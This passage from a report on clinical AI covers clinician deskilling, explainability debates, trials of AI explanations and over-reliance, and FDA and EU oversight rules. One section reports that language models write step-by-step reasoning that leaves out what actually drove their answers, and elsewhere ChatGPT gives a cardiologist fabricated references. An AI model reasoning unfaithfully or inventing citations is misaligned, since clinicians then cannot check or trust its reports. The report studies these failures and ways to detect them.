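The result is therefore consistent with both a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland, and a rise to about 31%. The Polish and Norwegian intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, or a fall of roughly two to five points. The two studies don't contradict each other, but it is also possible that AI had no effect and the Polish fall had another cause.

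The rise in the inexperienced group's detection rate, from 31.9% to 36.3%, is misleading. Three of the seven doctors, who were among those with the lowest rates, did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. The other four went from 37.5% to 38.8%. The group did so few examinations that the study had only about a 45% chance of detecting a five-point fall in its rate, according to a simple calculation that ignores differences between doctors.

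### Why the two studies may differ

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect of AI may wear off once doctors stop using it. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. If they are right, the Polish results are more relevant to a sudden outage, when staff were working with AI the day before, and the Norwegian results to a planned withdrawal.

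The studies also counted different things. Detection of advanced adenomas did not decline in Poland, so the doctors there may have overlooked mainly small growths, and the Norwegian measure excluded polyps under 5 mm. The software didn't raise the detection rate of experienced Norwegian endoscopists, so they may have paid it little attention and been unlikely to come to depend on it.

Ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill among the inexperienced Norwegians, whose last phase came about 17 months after their first on average. By then they were also seeing older patients and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease, and both changes make polyps easier to find. The number of endoscopists was so small that one or two people can shift the result. Of the six experienced Norwegians, three got worse and three got better. Neither study included doctors who worked without AI throughout, so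 we can't tell how much detection changed for other reasons.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) reports seemingly more reassuring results from one Japanese centre. Researchers there analysed more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies over three years and saw no decline in doctors' performance without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. However, the team included developers of the software, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

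A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI than with it. It suggests that the software may distract them with trivial growths. The patients were not randomised, so those examined without AI may have had more cancer. Clinics still have good reason to track dangerous growths separately, because a steady overall detection rate could hide a decline in finding them.

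### Trainees

Doctors who learn with AI have no earlier record of unassisted work to compare with their later performance. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) instead compared six newly trained endoscopists in Poland, three who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies each endoscopist did without AI after training.

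The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the other doctors. They found sessile lesions, which are flatter and easier to miss, in 12.5%, compared with 7.1%. They also seem to have inspected the bowel for longer, though 38% of the inspection times were missing. Orzeszko and colleagues think the doctors learned to look more carefully from the frequent alerts during training.

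This is encouraging, but the comparison is between two groups of three trainees, who were not randomly assigned. One gifted doctor could account for much of the gap. The average over 1,000 examinations also includes those done after a doctor has had plenty of time to learn what her training left out, but a clinic whose AI has just failed needs to know how well she would do in the first few dozen.

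*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. AI helped these doctors find more adenomas while they used it. The review's priority question for research is how they later perform without AI.

In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (2025), Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues had eight radiology trainees score lung damage on 150 chest X-rays with no AI, with AI on request and with AI built into the task. An experiment of this size can show how AI changes a trainee's reading, but not how well she could read alone after several years of using it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* finds no direct evidence of deskilling in ultrasound, but warns that trainees who learn anatomy and measurement only with AI may never learn to tell when the AI is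 wrong. The mammography experiment in the previous section somewhat supports this worry, since inexperienced radiologists were the most easily misled by false suggestions.

### Hospitals and their workforce

*The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* uses a model of radiologists' tasks to predict that they are unlikely to lose jobs to AI within five years. The number of scans is growing fast enough to fill the time that AI saves.

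That forecast is reassuring about the number of radiologists, but a country could employ more of them than it does now and still have too few who regularly read mammograms without AI. If AI-supported screening needs fewer mammogram readers, as the Swedish trial suggests, the radiologists it frees could move to other scans and gradually get out of practice at reading mammograms. A hospital that replaces retiring experts with doctors who have always used AI may also eventually have nobody who can teach trainees to work without it.

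### A comparison with airline pilots

The Polish researchers compared their result with aviation in their reply to a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). They cited *Flying the needles* (2016), in which Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator and measured how far they strayed from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings and use automation heavily, strayed further than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did.

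The pilots were not randomly assigned to long or short routes, and steering an aircraft is a different skill from spotting a polyp. Still, the comparison suggests that seniority may not keep a doctor's skills from declining when she is out of practice. If so, a hospital should ask how many cases she has handled without AI in the past few months, as well as how many years she has worked.

### Remedies

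Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of "AI-off practice", in routine work or in simulation, but report no test of either in their letter. In the Polish study, the software was off for nearly half of the examinations after installation, which amounted to an unplanned test of AI-off practice in routine work. Unassisted detection still fell, so if AI caused the fall, regular unassisted work did not prevent it.

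Practising without AI also has a downside for patients. An endoscopist who does 1,000 examinations a year might do 100 of them without AI to stay in practice. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, she would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients a year than if she always used AI.

Suppose the practice completely prevents a six-point fall in her unassisted detection. It would make up for those eight patients only if outages forced her to do about 135 more examinations without AI, which is about seven weeks' work. Few clinics are likely to lose their AI for that long every year, so outages alone do not justify this much practice on patients. The case is much stronger if practice also makes her more careful when the AI is on, because a gain of one percentage point in the other 900 examinations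 would find nine more patients with adenomas.

Simulation avoids this drawback. A clinic could show doctors recorded examinations with known answers and tell them what they missed. But doctors who know they are being tested may concentrate harder than they would at the end of a long day, so good scores would not guarantee good results with patients.

Radiologists can also read each scan before they see the AI's marks, so that they practise on every case and every patient still gets the benefit of AI. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of lung-scan studies, says that this preserves their skill, though this is inferred from how the method works, not measured. Reading took an average of 78 seconds longer per scan, an increase that could be due to chance. If it is real, a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day would need over an hour more each day.

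Hospitals do not yet have a good reason to make trainees master colonoscopy before giving them access to AI. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before using AI and showed no clear loss of skill, but the study had no comparison group that started with AI. The small Polish training study is evidence against delaying access, since the doctors who trained with AI did better afterwards.

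Van de Sande and colleagues also propose that hospitals track results with and without AI separately. This could reveal a loss of skill that good assisted results would hide, though it would not prevent the loss. It works better for departments than for individuals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a clinic would need about 820 unassisted examinations before the change and another 820 after it. An endoscopist who did 100 a year would need more than 16 years to do that many.

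### Skills that clinicians can let go

Losing a skill does not always harm patients. A doctor's ability to provide good care without AI is valuable only if patients may one day depend on it. Van de Sande and colleagues call it "skill reallocation" when a reliable tool takes over part of a job and clinicians turn their attention to the rest. An endoscopist who spends less effort searching each video frame might spend more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* makes a similar case for handing over documentation, billing and scheduling, though it warns that early-career doctors may fail to acquire essential skills.

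Van de Sande and colleagues argue that reallocation becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities they would need if the automation were absent, degraded or misleading. In practice, a hospital can let a skill lapse if it can detect the system's errors without that skill and if, during an outage, patients can safely wait or somebody else can do the work. It also needs a way to rebuild the skill or buy a replacement system if the current one is permanently withdrawn.

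Calculating a complex radiotherapy plan by hand meets these conditions in most departments, because a second program and a set of detectors can reveal a wrong dose, and treatment can usually wait a day or two. Reading emergency brain scans does not meet them, because a patient with a stroke cannot wait for the software to be restored.

Most colonoscopies can wait until an outage of the polyp-detection software ends, but an adenoma that both the doctor and the software miss may stay hidden until it becomes a cancer years later. Some endoscopists therefore have to remain good enough to check the software's work. A clinic might do better to give a few of them a lot of unassisted practice than to give all of them a little, provided those few can also cover urgent cases during an outage.

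## What does a clinician need in order to check an opaque recommendation?

Even a clinician who has kept her skills needs information to check an AI recommendation against. The most useful information tends to look different when the recommendation is wrong than when it is right.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 right and 100 wrong, and writes an explanation for each. If the explanations sound convincing for 95% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones, a clinician will read 945 convincing explanations, of which 90 (9.5%) support a wrong recommendation. Without the explanations, 10% of the recommendations she saw would have been wrong, so they hardly help. Now suppose she compares each recommendation with the patient's latest test results, and this raises a doubt about 2% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. Only 30 of the 912 recommendations that raise no doubt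 are wrong (3.3%), compared with 70 of the 88 that do, so those 88 are well worth her time.

### The dispute over explanation

The usual remedy for opacity is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has made its prediction. For an X-ray, this is often a saliency map, which colours the areas that most influenced the prediction.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on explanations of opaque models. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, so a simpler one must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user cannot tell which cases are in the other 10%. A saliency map shows which parts of an image affected the model's output, but not how the model used them. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse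 flute" look essentially the same on a photograph of a dog.

Rudin would use models that are interpretable by design, such as a short scoring rule that a doctor can read from start to finish. She calls it a myth that such models are necessarily less accurate. When she worked to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the model helped her team find faults in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

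A readable model also makes wrong inputs easier to spot. Rudin describes a criminal-risk score that needs more than 130 entries. If each entry has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of scores would contain at least one error. A medical rule with three entries would contain an error about 3% of the time, and a doctor could check all three entries in seconds.

Defenders of opaque models argue that doctors already rely on treatments they don't fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. They trust these drugs because of how patients do on them. But a convincing explanation can mislead doctors. Surgeons performed drastic breast cancer operations for decades because of a plausible theory about how to prevent recurrence, until trials showed that the theory was false. On this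 view, a hospital should choose the model that performs best in tests, even if nobody can explain how it reaches its recommendations.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous testing, including on data from outside the institution that built the model, and caution against requiring explainability for clinical use.

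Both sides therefore distrust post hoc explanations and disagree mainly about what should replace them. The choice depends largely on how much less accurate a readable model would be, which varies with the data. Rudin's case is strongest for tables of meaningful measurements, such as blood results. She thinks some interpretability can be built into image software without losing accuracy, but accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Her paper is also older than today's chatbots, and no readable model seems able to do what a language model does with free-text notes.

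The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk gives each side some support. A doctor who could read the model would have noticed the strange rule about asthma. Strict limits on the model's use would also have protected patients, because it had learned to predict who would die under usual care, not who needed intensive care.

Neither remedy lets the clinician be sure that a recommendation is right for her patient. A test may show that a model is 95% accurate, but she doesn't know whether this patient is among the 5% it gets wrong. A readable model shows her how it reached its answer, but the answer can still be wrong because the data leave something out. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Several experiments have tested that claim.

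### Experiments on explanations

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. They assessed two written cases without AI and then six with it. For three of the six, the AI was a deliberately biased model. About half of the clinicians also saw image explanations of the AI's predictions.

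| | Change from the 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss from the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they could have recovered more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians either missed this warning or didn't know how to interpret it.

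Explanations have added little in some other imaging studies. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. It was 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map, but that extra gain could be due to chance. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias.

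Some results are more favourable to explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* tested software that recognises genetic syndromes from faces. Wrong predictions lowered users' confidence more when they came with an explanation, but the estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive.

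Seeing an AI's step-by-step reasoning improved radiologists' accuracy the most. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The other two formats made no significant difference compared with working alone.

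Spitzer and colleagues think GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists judge whether it was right, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time, much like those who saw only the diagnosis. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning contained errors (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%), which suggests they did not check it closely. Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. The reasoning had no significant effect in cases where every format was equally right or wrong, though this comparison left out many cases where it could have mattered most.

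Citations can also make wrong answers more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians scored 70.8% alone and 82.6% with a language model. When the physicians were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. When they were right and the model was wrong, they resisted its answer 92% of the time without a citation but only 35% with one. Answers with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

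*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a smaller shift in the same direction. A more detailed display with explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 67.8% to 77.4%, but cut the share of wrong advice they rejected from 43.8% to 35.4%. Because the AI was right three-quarters of the time, the share of correct decisions still rose from about 62% to 67%, though people would have got 75% right by always following the AI. A more detailed display can therefore raise average accuracy simply by making people agree with the AI more often, which puts patients at greater risk if the AI starts making more mistakes.

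### Whether written reasoning shows what produced the answer

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A language model's step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, can leave out the deciding factor, even though it reads like a record of how the model reached its conclusion. If a doctor mentions in her question that a senior colleague suspects a blood clot, the model may agree because of that remark but cite only the patient's symptoms to justify its answer.

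*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which features of the prompt steered models' answers, but the models' explanations never included those features. It also cites Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that models made up justifications after the fact in response to ordinary prompts too, at rates that varied widely between commercial models.

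Researchers can test whether a step in a model's written reasoning affects its answer by removing that step. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes such a test with 100 medical exam questions. A model gives an answer and its reasoning, and the researchers then blank out one step at a time and ask again. They count a step as causal if removing it changes the answer. This test can miss steps that matter, because the model may recover the same information from another step.

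*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) removes clinical details from the question instead. If a model's explanation cites swollen ankles as the reason for a heart failure diagnosis, deleting that detail from the case should affect the model's answer. The paper argues that accuracy, consistency and agreement with other models are misleading signs of whether a model's explanation is faithful. Evidence from medicine is still limited. The closest clinical test in the 2026 review was small and used only multiple-choice questions, and the review found no clinical study that examined what happens inside the model.

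Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that some of these tests are too harsh. A short explanation has to leave things out, so failing to mention a hint doesn't prove that the rest is false. For some models, more than half of the explanations labelled unfaithful counted as faithful on other measures. When the researchers let the models write more, the models mentioned the hint more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. The paper does not claim that all written reasoning is faithful.

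A model's written reasoning may be more informative for hard cases than for easy ones. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025) argues that a model may need to write out its steps to solve a hard case, but may do so for an easy one only because it has learned to. The article offers no data, and it warns that future models may reason in a form that people can't read.

An unfaithful explanation can still help a clinician if it contains facts she can check. If the model writes that a patient's kidney function has fallen, she can look at the blood results, whatever led the model to its answer. But checking one patient's facts would not reveal whether the model gives different advice to patients with different insurance, for example. To find that out, somebody would have to compare its recommendations across many patients.

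A clinician similarly needs to check that a cited study exists, supports the claim and applies to this patient. Mint reports that Paul Friedman, a cardiologist at the Mayo Clinic, asked ChatGPT about implanting a defibrillator soon after heart surgery. It gave him several realistic references, but a colleague found that they were fabricated. Friedman now reads at least the abstracts. Dean Seehusen, a family doctor in Georgia, uses a tool that draws only on vetted medical sources, and he checks its references about a quarter of the time. Vetted sources make a fabricated study less likely, but the tool could still misstate a real study's findings or cite one that doesn't apply to the patient.

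### Practical aids to checking

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two main groups of remedies for over-reliance. One group encourages users to weigh the evidence themselves, and the other helps them understand the AI system. The experiments on explanations give hospitals more reason to try the first group. The times in the table below are rough estimates, not measurements.

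| Aid | How it helps | What it can miss | Extra time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgement first | Keeps the AI's answer from influencing the clinician's | Errors in data that both use | Seconds for a scan, minutes for a complex diagnosis |
| Stated uncertainty | Directs attention to doubtful outputs | Confident errors | A few seconds |
| Abstention on unfamiliar cases | Withholds advice that the system has no basis for | Unusual cases that look ordinary to the software | None for most cases, a full assessment for the rest |
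| Links to source data | Let the clinician compare the claim with the record | Errors in the record itself | 10 to 60 seconds |
| Alternatives with reasons against them | Prompt the clinician to look for conflicting evidence | Diagnoses missing from the list | A minute or more |
| A second model | Flags disagreement | Errors that the models share | Seconds, unless they disagree |

Evidence conflicts on whether clinicians should see an AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Anthony Cardillo, a pathologist in New York, told Mint that he and his colleagues look at it only after reaching a diagnosis, which keeps the two opinions independent. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which computer suggestions improved accuracy when they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis and hardly helped afterwards. Doctors who have settled on a diagnosis may be reluctant to change their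 minds. A hospital could address this by recording both opinions and sending disagreements to another clinician, instead of asking the first doctor to reconsider. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) supports combining independent human and AI judgements instead of giving people AI advice.

Stated uncertainty is useful only if it is accurate, meaning that about nine in ten of the outputs a system labels 90% certain should be right. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people recovered from the AI's errors most often when they saw its stated probabilities and least often when they saw explanations written by a language model, though the differences could be due to chance. Explanations did best in another task, so the best format may depend on the decision.

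Abstention goes further, because the clinician sees no answer. The embryo-scoring model trained on patients aged 28 to 38 could decline to score embryos from a woman of 43. This rule is easy to write because age is in the record. Recognising an unfamiliar disease is much harder for software, and there seems to be little evidence from clinics on how well it does so. An earlier experiment also found that withholding doubtful outputs can lead clinicians to miss more patients who are ill.

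Listing alternative diagnoses can make doctors more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses accepted GPT-4's top choice in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong, more than twice as often as those who saw one diagnosis. The researchers suggest that a long list looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of anything else. The list included a short justification for each diagnosis. A list that gave the evidence against each diagnosis might work better, but the trial did not test that.

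### How much checking fits into 45 seconds?

One radiologist at Northwestern estimates that he spends about 45 seconds on each X-ray report, down from 75, now that he checks an AI's draft. His estimate doesn't show whether he misses more or less than before. The time saved may have come entirely from typing and dictation. If he used to look at the image for 30 seconds and dictate for 45, he could still look for 30 seconds and have 15 left to read the draft.

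Saving 30 seconds on each of 200 X-rays gives a radiologist 100 minutes. An aid that takes ten seconds on every scan would use a third of that time. One that takes 30 seconds would use all of it, and a hospital short of radiologists would be tempted to drop it. A two-minute check on one scan in ten adds only 12 seconds per scan on average, and the radiologist would still save time if fewer than one scan in four needed the check. Longer checks are therefore practical if something reliable, such as stated uncertainty or a disagreement between two readers, identifies the scans that need them.

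Northwestern has also used AI to look for cases that people had missed. Mint reports that the AI reviewed a million scans taken over a year and highlighted 70 that humans had not flagged. Doctors checked those 70 and found five that needed follow-up. If each check took two minutes, checking all 70 would take less than two and a half hours. The yield was small, and the review could not find problems that both the radiologists and the AI had missed.

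### A worked example: an anticoagulant dose

The anticoagulant apixaban prevents blood clots. Doctors give it to people with atrial fibrillation to prevent strokes, but too much can cause dangerous bleeding. The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day. The US prescribing information halves this for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: age 80 or older, weight of 60 kg or less, and blood creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more, a sign of weak kidneys.

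Suppose an AI system recommends 2.5 mg for an 82-year-old man. His record gives his weight as 58 kg, but a nurse entered that figure 14 months ago, when he was recovering from a long illness. He now weighs 67 kg and should get 5 mg. The lower dose would leave him less protected against a stroke.

| | Opaque screen | Checkable screen |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 2.5 mg twice a day | 2.5 mg twice a day |
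| Support | "96% confident" | Matches the prescribing rule, using the data below |
| Reasons | "Based on age, weight and kidney function" | Age 82: yes. Weight 58 kg: yes. Creatinine 1.1 mg/dL: no |
| Date of the data | Missing | Creatinine yesterday, weight 14 months ago |
| What would change the dose | Missing | A weight above 60 kg would make it 5 mg |
| Choices | Accept or reject | Enter a new weight, change the dose or ask a pharmacist |

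The opaque screen gives the doctor no reason to suspect the weight, even if the model really used those three factors and is right for 96% of patients. The checkable screen gives her a reason in about ten seconds, and weighing the man takes another minute. The other aids might not have helped, because she would probably have used the same 58 kg if she had chosen a dose before seeing the AI's, and a second model would probably have used it too.

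Here a simple rule gives the right answer, so a hospital would hardly need an opaque model to calculate the dose. A recommendation that departs from the rule is harder to check. Suppose the record shows the correct 67 kg, but the model still recommends 2.5 mg because it predicts from the patient's notes that he is likely to bleed. A good screen would show the doctor that this is half the standard dose and link to the notes about any earlier bleeding. She could check those facts, but no screen could show her in a minute whether the lower dose would be better for him. Unless a trial has shown that patients do better when doctors follow the model's departures from the rule, she should start from the standard dose and ask a specialist if the notes worry her.

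A hospital can test a screen like this before using it on patients. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which researchers replaced the explanations for insulin doses with shuffled, faulty ones without telling the clinicians. For apixaban, the hospital could put outdated patient weights into some practice cases and count how many doctors notice with each screen. If no more doctors notice with the checkable screen, its extra detail takes up their time without helping them catch the error.

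## What do regulators require of medical AI and of those who oversee it?

In the United States, whether the FDA reviews decision support software can depend on whether a clinician can check its recommendations. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion.

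### The FDA's test for decision support

Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, and does not replace or direct her judgement.
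- It lets her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

To meet the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that makers list the data their software needs and explain in plain language how they built and tested the software. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag any that are missing. The algorithm may be complex or secret if the clinician still gets enough information. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check it, and the FDA notes that automation bias gets worse under time pressure.

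The FDA's examples cover many of the systems that hospitals already use.

| Software | Device? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drug advice that follows the approved label | No, if the clinician can review its basis | Uses ordinary medical information |
| Ranked depression treatments, without full reports of the studies behind them | Yes | The clinician cannot review the basis |
| One recommended care pathway for chronic back pain | Yes, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules | Gives a single recommendation |
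| Sepsis alarm | Yes | Supports an urgent decision |
| Radiotherapy planning from scans | Yes | Analyses images and produces a treatment plan |
| Mealtime insulin calculator for patients | Yes | The user is not a professional |

By these criteria, the checkable apixaban screen in the previous section could avoid review if it only applied the label's dosing rule, but the opaque screen probably could not. Similarly, the FDA treats a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram as a device because the tool does not adequately disclose its inputs or the variables that influenced its advice.

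A product that meets all four criteria needs no FDA review before sale and is not subject to the rules on reporting device faults. Its maker should still describe how it tested the software, but the agency does not have to check the description. Under the January guidance, the FDA also no longer intends to enforce device requirements for software that gives only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency would still regulate a tool that predicted a heart attack or stroke within 24 hours, but not one that used the same data to estimate longer-term risk.

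The exemption makes sense for a tool that matches a diagnosis to a guideline, because a doctor can read the guideline, but it is harder to defend for a complicated model. It depends on what the maker intends and displays, but experiments have found that clinicians often accept wrong advice even when they can see the reasons for it. The FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases". A maker can therefore avoid review without showing that clinicians catch the software's errors.

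### A discussion paper on generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper on a different approach to devices that use generative AI, such as language models. The paper is not binding. The FDA states on the paper's web page that the document is not draft or final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

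Few products would be affected today. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. But *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, describes one that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The product, UpDoc, talks with the patient but follows a fixed underlying protocol. If that description is right, MedTech Dive's report is wrong, and so is Mesko's statement that the FDA had authorised no such device by September 2026.

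#### Two axes of risk

The FDA would place each function on a grid according to how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. The levels of independence range from providing general information, to giving advice that directs an action, to acting under supervision, to acting alone.

Advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy would rank low, while advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency visit would rank high, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower its rank. The agency would also count unnecessary referrals as harm, so a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would not score well.

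#### Competency tests

Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains why the FDA took medical training as its model. Testing a device on every question a user might type is impractical, just as it would be to test a doctor on every patient she might meet, so the agency would instead test the device's abilities in two stages.

The maker would first run benchmarks on the finished product, not just on the underlying model. Innolitics lists ten areas to test, including whether the device recognises emergencies, stays within its intended use, signals uncertainty, calculates doses correctly and performs equally well for people with different accents. The maker would then confirm performance in more realistic conditions. It could use old patient records, run the device silently alongside normal care, have actors play patients, ask clinicians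 to judge real cases or conduct a prospective trial. Riskier devices would need stronger evidence, but not all would need a trial.

#### More monitoring after release

The FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring once patients are using a device. For this monitoring, makers could repeat benchmark tests, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for drift. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency also asks how to divide this work among manufacturers, clinicians and hospitals.

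Monitoring can find problems that a study before release would miss, but only if somebody reviews enough cases. Suppose a device makes a dangerous error in one patient in 10,000. A study of 1,000 patients has about a 10% chance of including at least one such error. If 100,000 people then use the device each month, about ten of them will be given a dangerous error. Clinicians who review 1,000 random cases a month also have only about a 10% chance of seeing one that month. They would be much more likely to see one if they selected cases that ended in an emergency visit or a complaint.

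#### Third-party foundation models

Many device makers build on foundation models whose training data and design they know little about. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the supplier of such a model may also influence when a device refuses to answer and which version of the model it runs. The FDA asks how device makers could detect and control changes that the supplier makes on its own initiative.

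Under one proposal, the developer of a foundation model would give the FDA a confidential "master file" covering the model's training data, its known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications, but they would still have to prove that their products worked, and the FDA would not be approving the model itself. Filing would be voluntary. The agency acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and the incentive might be weakest for those with the worst records.

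#### The comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the idea of two axes but objects to much of the detail in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two makers could place the same product in different parts of the grid. It also worries that small changes in wording could lead to large differences in regulation, so that companies design around the boundaries instead of reducing risk.

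The Chamber also rejects the term "competency" because it implies that software has general, human-like ability. It would rather test specific tasks. This disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because most of the FDA's ten areas are already quite specific. The disagreement about patients is more substantial. The FDA is considering a higher risk rating for some tools because patients can't check their outputs, while the Chamber argues that the rating should depend on the safeguards between an output and an action. The Chamber's approach is reasonable for a tool that prepares questions for a later appointment, but it offers little reassurance about one that tells a patient to change a dose tonight, since the patient may be the only safeguard.

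Innolitics strongly favours shifting the burden of evidence to after release, arguing that studies before launch can bankrupt a company and test only one version. It has a stake in this, because it sells regulatory and engineering services to medical AI companies. The AMA is more cautious. Under its June 2026 policy, AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously.

Congress may change the limits of FDA oversight of AI before the FDA does. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a discussion draft by Senator Bill Cassidy that would specify which AI products the FDA oversees and which fall under the federal office for health-record technology. It would also let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis. The draft is open for comment until 1 December.

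### The European Union's duty of human oversight

European law takes a more direct approach than the FDA's decision-support test. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a "high-risk" system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
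- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act also requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gives a radiologist 45 seconds per scan might struggle to show that she has enough support, though the Act sets no minimum time.

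Neither article requires a clinician to approve every output. The amount of oversight required depends on the risk, the setting and how autonomous the system is. An insulin pump could therefore comply through dose limits, alarms and a way to stop it, without anyone approving each adjustment.

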